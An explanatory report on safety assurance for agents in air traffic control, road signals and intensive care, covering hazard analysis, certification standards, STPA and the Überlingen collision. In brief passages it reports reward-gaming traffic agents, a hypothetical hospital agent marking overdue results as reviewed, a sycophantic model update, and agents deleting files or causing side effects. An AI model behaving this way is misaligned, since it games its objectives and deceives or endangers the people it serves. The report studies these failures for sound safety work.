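# Safety and Assurance of Agent-Based Systems in Aviation, Traffic Control and Medicine

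## What agents do in these domains and how safety-critical software is assured

An agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal with some freedom. In air traffic control, an agent might work out the landing order for arriving aircraft and propose a speed for each. At a road junction, it might decide how long to hold a green light, and in an intensive care unit, it might watch a patient's readings and turn the oxygen up or down. A wrong action in any of these places can injure or kill someone, so engineers have to produce evidence and argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. They call this work assurance and have practised it on aircraft and medical devices for decades, mostly on software whose behaviour they could specify in full before building it.

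### Agents, control programs and predictors

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about which programs count as agents. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, so the definition used here also requires some freedom in how the system reaches its goal.

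A fixed control program follows its set steps regardless of conditions. A signal controller running a timetable gives the north–south road thirty seconds of green whether or not any cars are waiting. More elaborate programs can be just as rigid. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, point out that a standard program, once started, runs to completion without reassessing whether its steps still make sense, while software managing air traffic has to be able to change its plan partway through.

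A prediction model falls short of being an agent for a different reason, which is that it doesn't act on its estimates. Software that estimates the probability of a tumour from a scan, or an aircraft's landing time from radar, only gives the estimate to a person. If developers connect the software to something that acts on the estimate, the combined system is an agent.

### Agents with written rules, goals and plans

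OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) is an early example from aviation. Australian researchers began building it around 1990 to help Sydney airport's Flow Director, the controller who sets the order and times of landings. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes one software agent for each arriving aircraft and five for the whole airport. One of the five works out the landing order, one models the wind, and one checks that proposed instructions preserve separation, the minimum distance that controllers keep between aircraft. A fourth coordinates the others, and the fifth runs the Flow Director's display.

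Their worked example has three aircraft bound for one runway that can take a landing every three minutes. Without intervention, aircraft S1, N and S2 would land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03. The sequencing agent schedules them for 01:00, 01:03 and 01:06, because bringing S1 forward by a minute cuts the total delay from six minutes to four. The agent for N then has to delay it by one minute. Circling in a holding pattern would take at least four minutes, so the agent offers the Flow Director two other options, flying 7.5 nautical miles further or descending at 280 knots instead of 300. If the Flow Director picks the slower descent and N then passes a radio beacon a minute late, its agent goes back to 300 knots, which still puts N on the runway at 01:03.

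The Flow Director could override any of this, and other controllers remained responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Rao and Georgeff reported that by 1995 OASIS was running up to seventy or eighty agents at once in trials on live radar data from Sydney.

Ljungberg and Lucas compared OASIS with conventional programs already in service. COMPAS, in use at Frankfurt from 1989, computed a landing order but did not follow the aircraft afterwards or suggest detailed instructions. MAESTRO, at Orly near Paris, did monitor each aircraft's progress against the plan, though its developers wrote it as a conventional real-time program. There is therefore no sharp line between agents and conventional programs, and how much a system decides for itself matters more for assurance than whether it is called an agent.

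Each OASIS agent follows the belief-desire-intention design, which takes its terms from philosophy and implements them as data structures. Beliefs hold current information about the world, such as an aircraft's position; desires hold objectives; and intentions hold the plans the agent has adopted. On each pass through its main loop, the program reads new events, lists the plans that fit them, adopts some, carries out the next step, and discards any goal it has reached or can no longer reach.

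Storing intentions separately lets an agent keep a plan and reconsider it only under set conditions. If the agent recalculated everything whenever the wind shifted, its answer might come too late to use, but if it never recalculated, it would continue with a plan that no longer works. The OASIS sequencing agent keeps its schedule until every aircraft has landed or it finds that the next one cannot meet its assigned time. Because this rule is written explicitly, engineers can review and test it.

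Barbara Hayes-Roth's group at Stanford University built GUARDIAN for intensive care, where it had to handle more tasks at once. *Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993) describes a patient on a ventilator who is getting too little oxygen. GUARDIAN raises the oxygen supply, then diagnoses a pneumothorax, a hole in the lung that lets air into the chest cavity and squeezes the lungs. The plan is to insert a chest tube immediately. GUARDIAN postpones working out how to return the patient's blood oxygen to normal until the pressure in the airway has dropped.

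In another of Hayes-Roth's scenarios, which matters more for safety, a patient develops low blood pressure and then high airway pressure. Under one priority rule, GUARDIAN sets aside the low blood pressure, keeps up its general monitoring and treats the airway problem sooner. Under a different rule, it works on both problems but monitors the patient's other readings less closely. Hayes-Roth thinks either could be better overall, depending on how one values the outcomes. Neither behavior is a programming error, and a test that looked only for departures from the specification would pass both.

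The version she reported on tracked about twenty variables continuously and had run on a few simple scenarios. The abstract *GUARDIAN* (1994) describes the system as still experimental and intended for patients recovering from heart surgery.

### Trained agents, language models with tools, and groups

People wrote the plans and rules that OASIS and GUARDIAN follow. With reinforcement learning, developers leave most of that work to training. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the method as learning by trial and error, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts to collect as much reward as it can over time. Training produces a policy, which maps each situation the agent observes to an action. To train a traffic-signal agent, developers might penalise every second that cars wait at a simulated junction.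 They choose the penalty and the simulator, but nobody writes the rule for when to change the lights. If a neural network stores the policy, an engineer who inspects it finds a very large set of numbers rather than written rules.

A language model is trained on large amounts of text, and by itself it only produces more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the model's input, scans the output for a request to use one, runs that tool and adds the result to the input. It repeats these steps until the task ends. A clinical agent could look up a patient's blood results, compare them with a guideline and draft a prescription. Much of its specification may be a page of instructions in ordinary English, so it can take on tasks that nobody programmed individually, and nobody has listed everything it might do. Developers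 can also combine the approaches, for example by letting a language model choose among plans that people wrote.

A multi-agent system is several agents, sometimes including people, whose actions affect one another. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* generally uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents and "AI agent" for a single one. In OASIS, if aircraft N had lost more time than a faster descent could recover, its agent would have requested a later landing slot, and S2 would have had to move as well. Road signals also affect one another, because a green light at one junction sends traffic to the next. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first ran Surtrac, a system for controlling these signals, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. Each junction plans its own timings from its own sensors and sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic coming their way.

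Ljungberg and Lucas argued that dividing up the work made OASIS robust, because one aircraft's agent could fail without stopping the others. They based this argument on the design and reported no failure tests. The design also assumed that every message between agents would arrive, and did not guarantee what the receiving agent would do with it. In groups of language-model agents, one agent's error can also spread and grow as the others build on it. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025), a paper unrelated to the intensive-care system, aims to detect this problem.

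### Early work on agent safety

An agent can achieve the goal it was given and still cause harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave two examples in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one, a robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give the agent's planning software "dont-disturb" constraints, which are conditions it must never break. If a condition is true at the start, a safe plan keeps it true in every later state. The agent need not repair violations that already existed. Before adding an action to a plan, the software compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If they conflict, it can try to prevent the harm, for example by copying a file to tape before deleting it, or it can drop the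 action and search for another. If it finds no harmless plan, the agent should refuse the order. A weaker "restore" constraint only requires the agent to restore the condition when it has finished, and a direct order overrides this requirement.

The comparison takes little computation, but the guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has fully predictable effects. No hospital ward or stretch of airspace meets these conditions. Weld and Etzioni recognized this and ended their paper by asking how to relax the conditions and how agent safety relates to the older field of software safety.

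A series of workshops took up such questions between 2004 and 2006. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) collects 22 papers from them, including *The First Law of Robotics* and one on using a "guardian agent" to keep medical multi-agent systems safe. The volume's introductory text, which the bookseller Ex Libris reproduces, defines security as a system's ability to deal with threats that other agents or systems cause on purpose, and safety as its ability to deal with any other threat to its goals.

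Safety engineers would object to the words "to its goals", since the pothole robot met its goal and still endangered drivers. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the classical usage, in which safety concerns harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. This usage fits aviation and medicine better. An attack that makes a system hurt people involves both safety and security.

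### From hazards to requirements, code and tests

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death, such as two aircraft on converging paths at the same height, or a ventilator delivering too little oxygen. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting, so a system can only be safe enough for a particular use. Hazards depend on the system's surroundings as much as on its code. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft.

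An autopilot illustrates the conventional process. Engineers first describe its environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the people involved, the sensors and how those sensors fail. They state what the autopilot must achieve there, such as holding altitude within some range. Then they look for hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and write safety requirements to prevent them or limit the damage. In civil aircraft, one such requirement is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Next they check that the requirements cover the hazards. If a safeguard introduces new hazards, as a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can, they repeat the process.

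The engineers also specify how the software is to work, write it, and verify that both the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements. They keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so they can find requirements without tests and code that no requirement calls for. Finally, they assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be. In the National Academies' example, traffic lights might need only the lowest of four integrity levels, while fly-by-wire flight controls would need the highest.

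Three standards turn this logic into rules for developers:

- **IEC 61508** covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general. Developers analyse the hazards, set an integrity level for each safety function, and apply methods suited to that level from first concept to decommissioning.
- **DO-178C** covers airborne software. Developers trace requirements to code and tests in both directions, and for the most critical software they must also show that the tests exercise every decision in the code, including each condition that can change its outcome. Ground systems such as OASIS come under a companion document, DO-278A.
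- **IEC 62304** covers medical device software. Manufacturers follow defined processes for development, risk management, maintenance and fixing problems, with stricter demands where a software failure could cause serious injury.

The approach has an excellent record in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no failure of verification has caused an accident to a modern aircraft, even though the methods are mostly code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). They attribute the failures that occurred to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Their main example is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The developers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing, and checking the code against the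 requirements could not have fixed that.

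## Why agents are harder to assure than ordinary software

With conventional software such as MCAS, an engineer who thinks to ask what happens when a sensor fails can work out the answer from the specification, but nobody can do this for many agents. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the difficulty to different stages of assurance. When a component learns its behaviour, engineers struggle to specify how it works and to verify that it meets the safety requirements. With a general-purpose language model, the difficulty starts earlier, because the developer doesn't know where customers will use it and so cannot describe its environment or look for hazards there. Whoever builds the model into a hospital or air traffic system must do that work.

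Agents with written plans, such as OASIS, do not have the problems that training causes. They still act in long sequences and alongside other agents, which causes other problems.

### Inputs that nobody can list

Conventional testing assumes that engineers can list a system's inputs, or at least sort them into groups and test some from each. An airspeed reading is a number within a known range, so a tester can try ordinary values, both ends of the range, impossible values and a missing signal. A patient's message to a clinical agent, however, can contain anything a person can type.

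The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. The agency thinks such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Sampling also becomes less informative, because two messages that mean the same thing to a doctor can lead a model to different answers. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to rewrite patient descriptions without changing the medical facts. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Physicians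 and five language models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original description.

On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%. When the patient's tone became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority decision did not change. Averaged across all types of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 3.6 points and that of two of the other models by 13 and 14, while the physicians' accuracy rose slightly.

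All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But testers can test for the effects of tone only if they think of it, and messages can differ in many other ways.

### Means the designer did not foresee

Hazard analysis depends on engineers knowing how the system will do its job. An agent that receives only a goal chooses its own means, as the pothole robot did when it left a steamroller on the highway. Reinforcement learning makes surprises more likely, because training searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward, whether or not a designer would have considered it.

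Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control some of the cars in a simulation of traffic joining a motorway. The true objective was mainly to keep journeys short, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed, which seems like nearly the same goal. Agents with small neural networks learned to slow the other traffic slightly and merge, while those with larger networks learned to stop before the motorway and never join it.

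An example with invented numbers shows why the agent earns more reward by stopping. Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90. If the waiting car stays where it is and the others continue at 100, the average is just over 95, but the waiting car's passengers never reach their destination.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five led to agents that did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as its neural network grew. A team could therefore test a small version of an agent thoroughly and still miss failures that appear in a larger one.

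Language-model agents can similarly exploit flaws in written instructions. A hospital agent told to reduce overdue test results might simply mark them as reviewed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this kind of behaviour after training in eight settings, five of which do not involve coding.

### Behaviour that comes from data

The tracing that DO-178C requires works only if particular pieces of code implement particular requirements. No number in a trained neural network corresponds to "keep these aircraft three miles apart", so there is nothing to trace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly warns that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements down into detailed ones, and that they cannot separate the behaviour from the data and learning process that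 produced it.

Developers might train a landing-sequence agent on two years of radar records from an airport where the wind nearly always favours the same runway. The agent may work well for months and then produce poor sequences on the first day aircraft have to land from the other direction. A code review would not find the fault, because it is a gap in the training data.

The developers could fill the gap if they knew about it, but such gaps are hard to find. According to the National Academies committee, it is hard even to define what a dataset from cameras or radar covers, because each input has so many values that it is far from every other input. Models are also poor at recognising when a new input is unlike anything in their training data.

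The committee also describes a 5% error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems may have to fail less often than once in a billion. The first figure is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, and a single misread image need not cause an accident. Even so, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

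It can also be unclear what an agent has to achieve to pass a test. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that acceptance criteria for a medical device should come from its design inputs, the written statements of what the device must do. The FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those statements for devices whose outputs vary. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or assessment.

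### Errors that build up over many steps

The design of conventional software determines which steps can follow which, so engineers can analyse the possible sequences. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with language-model agents, where the order of steps emerges from the text the model generates while running. As a result, small error rates matter more than they first appear to.

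Suppose a clinical agent takes twenty steps to prepare a patient's discharge from hospital, including reading the notes, comparing medicine lists, checking for interactions and sending the prescription. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one discharge in five would contain an error. To get 99% of discharges completely right, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

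The same formula gives the length of task an agent can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% per step and about 690 at 99.9%, so small improvements in each step allow much longer tasks.

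This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays steady by giving models a number for each word in a list and asking them to keep a running total as words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in one set of tests, got nearly every first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. The calculation was too optimistic for these models because their accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier record.

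Models that reason before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes. They also carried out far more steps. As of September 2025, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 in one turn. A low per-step error rate is therefore achievable on a simple task such as adding numbers, but reviewing a patient's medicines is much harder to get right.

Agents correct their errors more reliably when something alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They were worse at remembering steps when no error message prompted them, especially small steps at the end of a long job. In the hospital example, a pharmacy system might reject a badly formed prescription, and the agent would fix it. But the agent would receive no message if it forgot to check the patient's kidney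 function.

If the agent corrects half of its errors, the success rate over twenty steps rises from 82% to about 90%. If it corrects nine in ten, the rate rises to 98%. However, the remaining errors would mostly be the silent ones, which staff are also less likely to notice.

A correction also has to arrive in time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's use of tools can have irreversible real-world consequences. For example, cancelling a prescription does not remove a drug the patient has already taken. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* lists other failures that build up without crashing the software, including repeated retries and the gradual loss of safety constraints. Retrying a drug order could be dangerous if the original had gone through and the patient received two doses.

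During long tasks, the record of what the agent has done can become too long for the model's input. Developers compress the record to make it fit, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that compression can erase material without anyone noticing.

### Agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

Engineers normally verify components separately and then check how they fit together, which works when they know how the components will affect one another. This approach can fail when agents control traffic signals. Suppose the road between two junctions has room for 40 cars. In each cycle, the agent at the first junction sends 30 cars down the road to clear its queue, and the agent at the second lets 20 out to keep its cross street moving. An empty road would fill in four cycles. Cars then stop in the middle of the first junction and block the cross traffic, possibly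 including an ambulance. Neither agent has ever shown conflicting green lights, and each would pass a test at a single junction.

Training such agents together is difficult for the same reason. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that traffic at any moment results from the actions of several controllers, and that one action can affect traffic several steps later. When a queue forms, the learning algorithm cannot easily identify which agent caused it or when. Forecasts like those Surtrac's junctions exchange help with this, provided each agent acts sensibly on the forecasts it receives.

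People can be part of such a conflict too, as in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, where a controller and an automatic warning system gave one crew opposite instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe failures in complex systems where no component breaks but ordinary variations happen to coincide. They add that these failures get out of control more easily when tight coupling leaves little slack between events. Testing each agent separately will not reveal such failures.

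### Backups that fail together

Engineers traditionally cope with an unreliable component by adding a second one. If two agents each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in a million. That failure rate might be acceptable for uses where a single agent's is not.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures have a cause that makes both agents fail, as could happen if they use the same language model. These shared failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, occur once in 10,000 cases. The remaining, independent failures coincide less than once in a million cases. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as it would if all the failures were independent. Even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the pair would fail about once in 90,000 cases.

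Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. A system that cross-checks two agents misses these shared errors because it raises an alarm only when the agents disagree.

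Larger groups have the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted only 2.3%. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. But the result suggests that checking models in pairs can understate how often a whole group fails.

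Differences between agents can also be superficial. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote for the same tasks. For one task, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same flawed approach. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes using two models' responses to unrelated prompts, rather than their suppliers' names, to judge how different the models are.

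Bloomfield and Rushby think that independently developed backups probably increase safety significantly, but that it is very hard to show by how much. A safety case therefore cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the agent and its backup.

### Models that a supplier can change

Approval normally applies to a particular version of a system, on the assumption that this version stays in use until its maker changes it. But a clinical agent may rely on a language model that runs on another company's computers, and that company can update the model while the agent's own code stays the same.

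OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that combined several changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they made the model so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company's offline tests had generally looked good. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. ChatGPT is not a medical device, but a triage agent with such a model might start agreeing with patients who would rather not see a doctor. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device and is still asking how they could detect a supplier's changes.

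### The comparison with fallible people

Hospitals and control centres already depend on decision-makers whom nobody can fully inspect. No one can trace a controller's decision through her brain to a written requirement, or test a doctor on every patient he might meet. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA uses this reasoning in its discussion paper and considers assessing devices similarly to how medicine assesses physicians.

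People can also be inconsistent, sometimes more so than language models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) presented clinicians and models with cases either as descriptions written by people or as AI-generated conversations and summaries. The clinicians changed their recommendations about self-care, tests and referrals much more often than the models did. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a summary can leave out details that matter. Still, the result is the opposite of Gourabathina and colleagues' finding on tone.

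An agent may also remove more risk than it adds. EASA says that some AI applications in aviation already bring a demonstrable safety benefit. In medicine, suppose ward staff overlook ten of every 1,000 dangerous test results, and an agent catches eight of those but causes three new errors. Errors fall from ten to five, so rejecting the agent because nobody can explain its reasoning would leave patients worse off.

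This argument works against anyone who demands that agents be transparent or perfect, but evidence is still needed, because the ward's decision depends entirely on knowing those numbers, which are much easier to estimate for people. A medical examination covers a tiny sample of what a doctor will face. It is useful because long experience shows how people who pass tend to perform afterwards, and because new doctors spend years under supervision. An examiner can reasonably assume that a doctor who recognises a heart attack in a formal case description will also recognise it when a frightened patient describes it in slang. GPT-4o's results in the triage study show that the same assumption can fail for a model.

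Scale also matters, because a flaw in an agent is present everywhere that agent is in use, while one controller's misunderstanding affects only the aircraft she is handling. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They also cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are a hundred times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers, so matching human performance may not satisfy the public.

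The comparison with human performance helps an agent's case less when people already do the job well. The National Academies committee calculates from 2022 figures that someone could take a commercial jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Human pilots and controllers, and the systems that catch their mistakes, produced that record. An agent that takes over a controller's job has to match it, and even years of accident-free operation would be weak evidence that it does. In a clinic where dangerous results regularly go unread, errors are common enough that a trial of a few months could show whether an agent reduces them.

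## Defining the agent's job, its hazards and its safety target

Before a clinic can run such a trial, someone has to write down which results the agent should catch, for which patients, and what it should do when it finds one. Assurance begins with that statement. The developers then describe the conditions the agent will work in, look for ways it could contribute to harm, rate how severe the harm could be, and set a limit on how often it may happen. Later tests and proofs check the agent against these documents, so they cannot reveal a mistake in the documents themselves, as with MCAS.

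### Stating the intended function

The intended function is the written statement of what a system is for and what people must not use it for. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggests that before discussing how to approve a system, authorities ask applicants which high-level task it supports, which decisions or actions it may influence, where its operational domain ends, and which uses are prohibited.

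Take an agent that proposes headings to a controller handling aircraft in cruise. A poor statement of its function would be:

> The system uses AI to help controllers manage traffic safely and efficiently.

Nobody could test an agent against that sentence. "Help" might mean highlighting a symbol on the radar screen or sending instructions straight to the cockpit. A better statement, with invented figures, would be:

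> The agent monitors aircraft between 25,000 and 41,000 feet in one named sector. When it predicts that two of them will pass within 7 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next 4 to 12 minutes, it shows the sector controller up to three new headings for one of them. The controller decides whether to use a heading and gives the instruction by radio. Controllers must not rely on the agent to detect conflicts, and must not use it for aircraft in an emergency or to route traffic around thunderstorms. If the radar data is more than 10 seconds old, the agent shows no headings and displays a warning.

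Engineers can check every sentence of this definition. The 7 miles leave a margin over the 5 miles that controllers commonly have to keep between aircraft in cruise. The lower limit of 4 minutes keeps the agent out of the last moments before a possible collision, when other systems take over. The definition bans relying on the agent to detect conflicts because a controller who gets used to it may start to treat an empty display as proof that no conflict exists. A written ban will not stop this, so the hazard analysis should assume that some controllers will do it.

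EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation also has applicants list everyone who will use the system, with their responsibilities and expected training. Applicants then divide the tasks between the users and the system. A task can pass from one to the other, but they cannot both hold it at once. The paper also calls for scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected. For the heading agent, one such scenario would be the display going blank after a controller has accepted only the first of two turns.

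A careful statement of a medical product's intended function can still fail to describe what the product does. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their product claims. A chatbot sold as a source of health information might start by explaining what a beta blocker is and, ten messages later, tell the patient to skip tonight's dose. The statement of a language-model agent's intended function therefore has to cover what the agent does when a user leads it past its limits.

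### Bounding the operational domain

The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which evidence exists. Engineers have long recorded operating conditions for aircraft equipment, but EASA wants a more formal record for systems that learn, because the domain also determines what data developers must collect.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) contains such a record for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables of precomputed advice. Both aircraft must fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet at no more than 600 knots and broadcast their positions by radio. Traffic may be no denser than 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 75 aircraft within 20 nautical miles. The aircraft carrying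 the system must be able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute and turn at three degrees per second. The record excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures.

Under the format's rules, a list of included values covers every combination of them, so PYCASX has to work at top speed, minimum height and maximum traffic density all at once. If the developers leave a condition off the list, they are assuming it doesn't affect the system and have to check that assumption.

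Even this careful example has an inconsistency and a gap. Its description of operations places PYCASX in European class C airspace, but its table allows every latitude and longitude on Earth. The table also excludes "adverse conditions" without specifying what wind speed or visibility counts as adverse, so a pilot could not tell from it when to stop relying on the system.

The learned part of a system needs a more detailed description than the whole. In PYCASX, the network that gives vertical advice uses the difference in height between two aircraft, not their actual heights. Two years of data covering every altitude could still contain few cases with small height differences, which are the ones that matter. EASA uses this more detailed description as the starting point for learning assurance, its planned checks on data and training.

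The system must also detect when it has left its domain. EASA notes that this can be fairly simple when the inputs are a few readings or categories, but much harder when they are images or language. The heading agent's software can count the aircraft in the sector and check the age of the radar data. However, software for a triage agent meant only for adults who are not pregnant may have to rely entirely on what the patient chooses to mention.

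### Finding hazards in control actions

Aviation engineers usually start looking for hazards by working out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. If the heading agent stopped, the controller would have a little more work, but if it proposed a plausible heading that led towards another aircraft, the two aircraft could collide.

To find out how an accident could happen, engineers traditionally use fault trees, which work backwards from the accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it, or failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from each part's possible failures to their effects. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, point out that both methods come from work on physical components, which break at measurable rates. Software and people can contribute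 to an accident without anything breaking.

Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with such accidents. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the operation, which commands each controller can give, and what information comes back. Next they go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. For the heading agent, they would look for four kinds of unsafe command:

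- **Missing.** Two aircraft are converging and the agent shows no heading.
- **Wrong.** The agent proposes a heading that resolves one conflict and creates another.
- **Mistimed.** The heading appears after the controller has already turned the other aircraft.
- **Wrong duration.** The aircraft stays on the new heading too long because the agent never proposes a turn back to its route.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, including out-of-date information and mistaken beliefs, and write requirements to prevent them.

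### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau. The aircraft had approached each other at right angles at the same height (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft both have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

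At 21:33:24, a little over two minutes before the collision, an automatic alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe. According to the Aviation Safety Network, he tried to warn the Zurich controller responsible for the two aircraft but could not get through by telephone. At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tu-154 to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tu-154's crew kept descending, the Zurich controller repeated his instruction, and the 757's crew descended as TCAS had advised. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet.

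An STPA of the accident finds all four kinds of unsafe action:

| Kind | What happened | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The Tu-154's crew did not begin the climb that TCAS advised | National regulators and manufacturers interpreted the procedures for TCAS advice differently |
| Wrong | The controller repeated the order to descend after TCAS had advised a climb | TCAS did not send its advice to the controller |
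| Mistimed | The first order to descend came 43 seconds before the collision, too late to keep the required separation | The controller was alone at two workstations, and Karlsruhe could not reach him |
| Wrong duration | The Tu-154 kept descending for 36 seconds after the advice to climb | The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left |

A conventional failure analysis could have identified the telephone lines as a weak point, but it would have been less likely to find the central problem, because both TCAS units and the radio were working. That problem, which is easy to see in an STPA diagram, was that the controller and TCAS could both command the Tu-154's height, and the controller had no direct way to learn what TCAS had advised. The controller and TCAS held the same task at the same time, which EASA's concept paper now rules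 out when a person and an AI system share work.

The important unsafe actions are much easier to identify after an accident. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, could begin by reconstructing the events as both crews and the controller experienced them. An analyst working in advance has no such record and may list hundreds of possible unsafe actions. STPA gives no probabilities for deciding which to address first.

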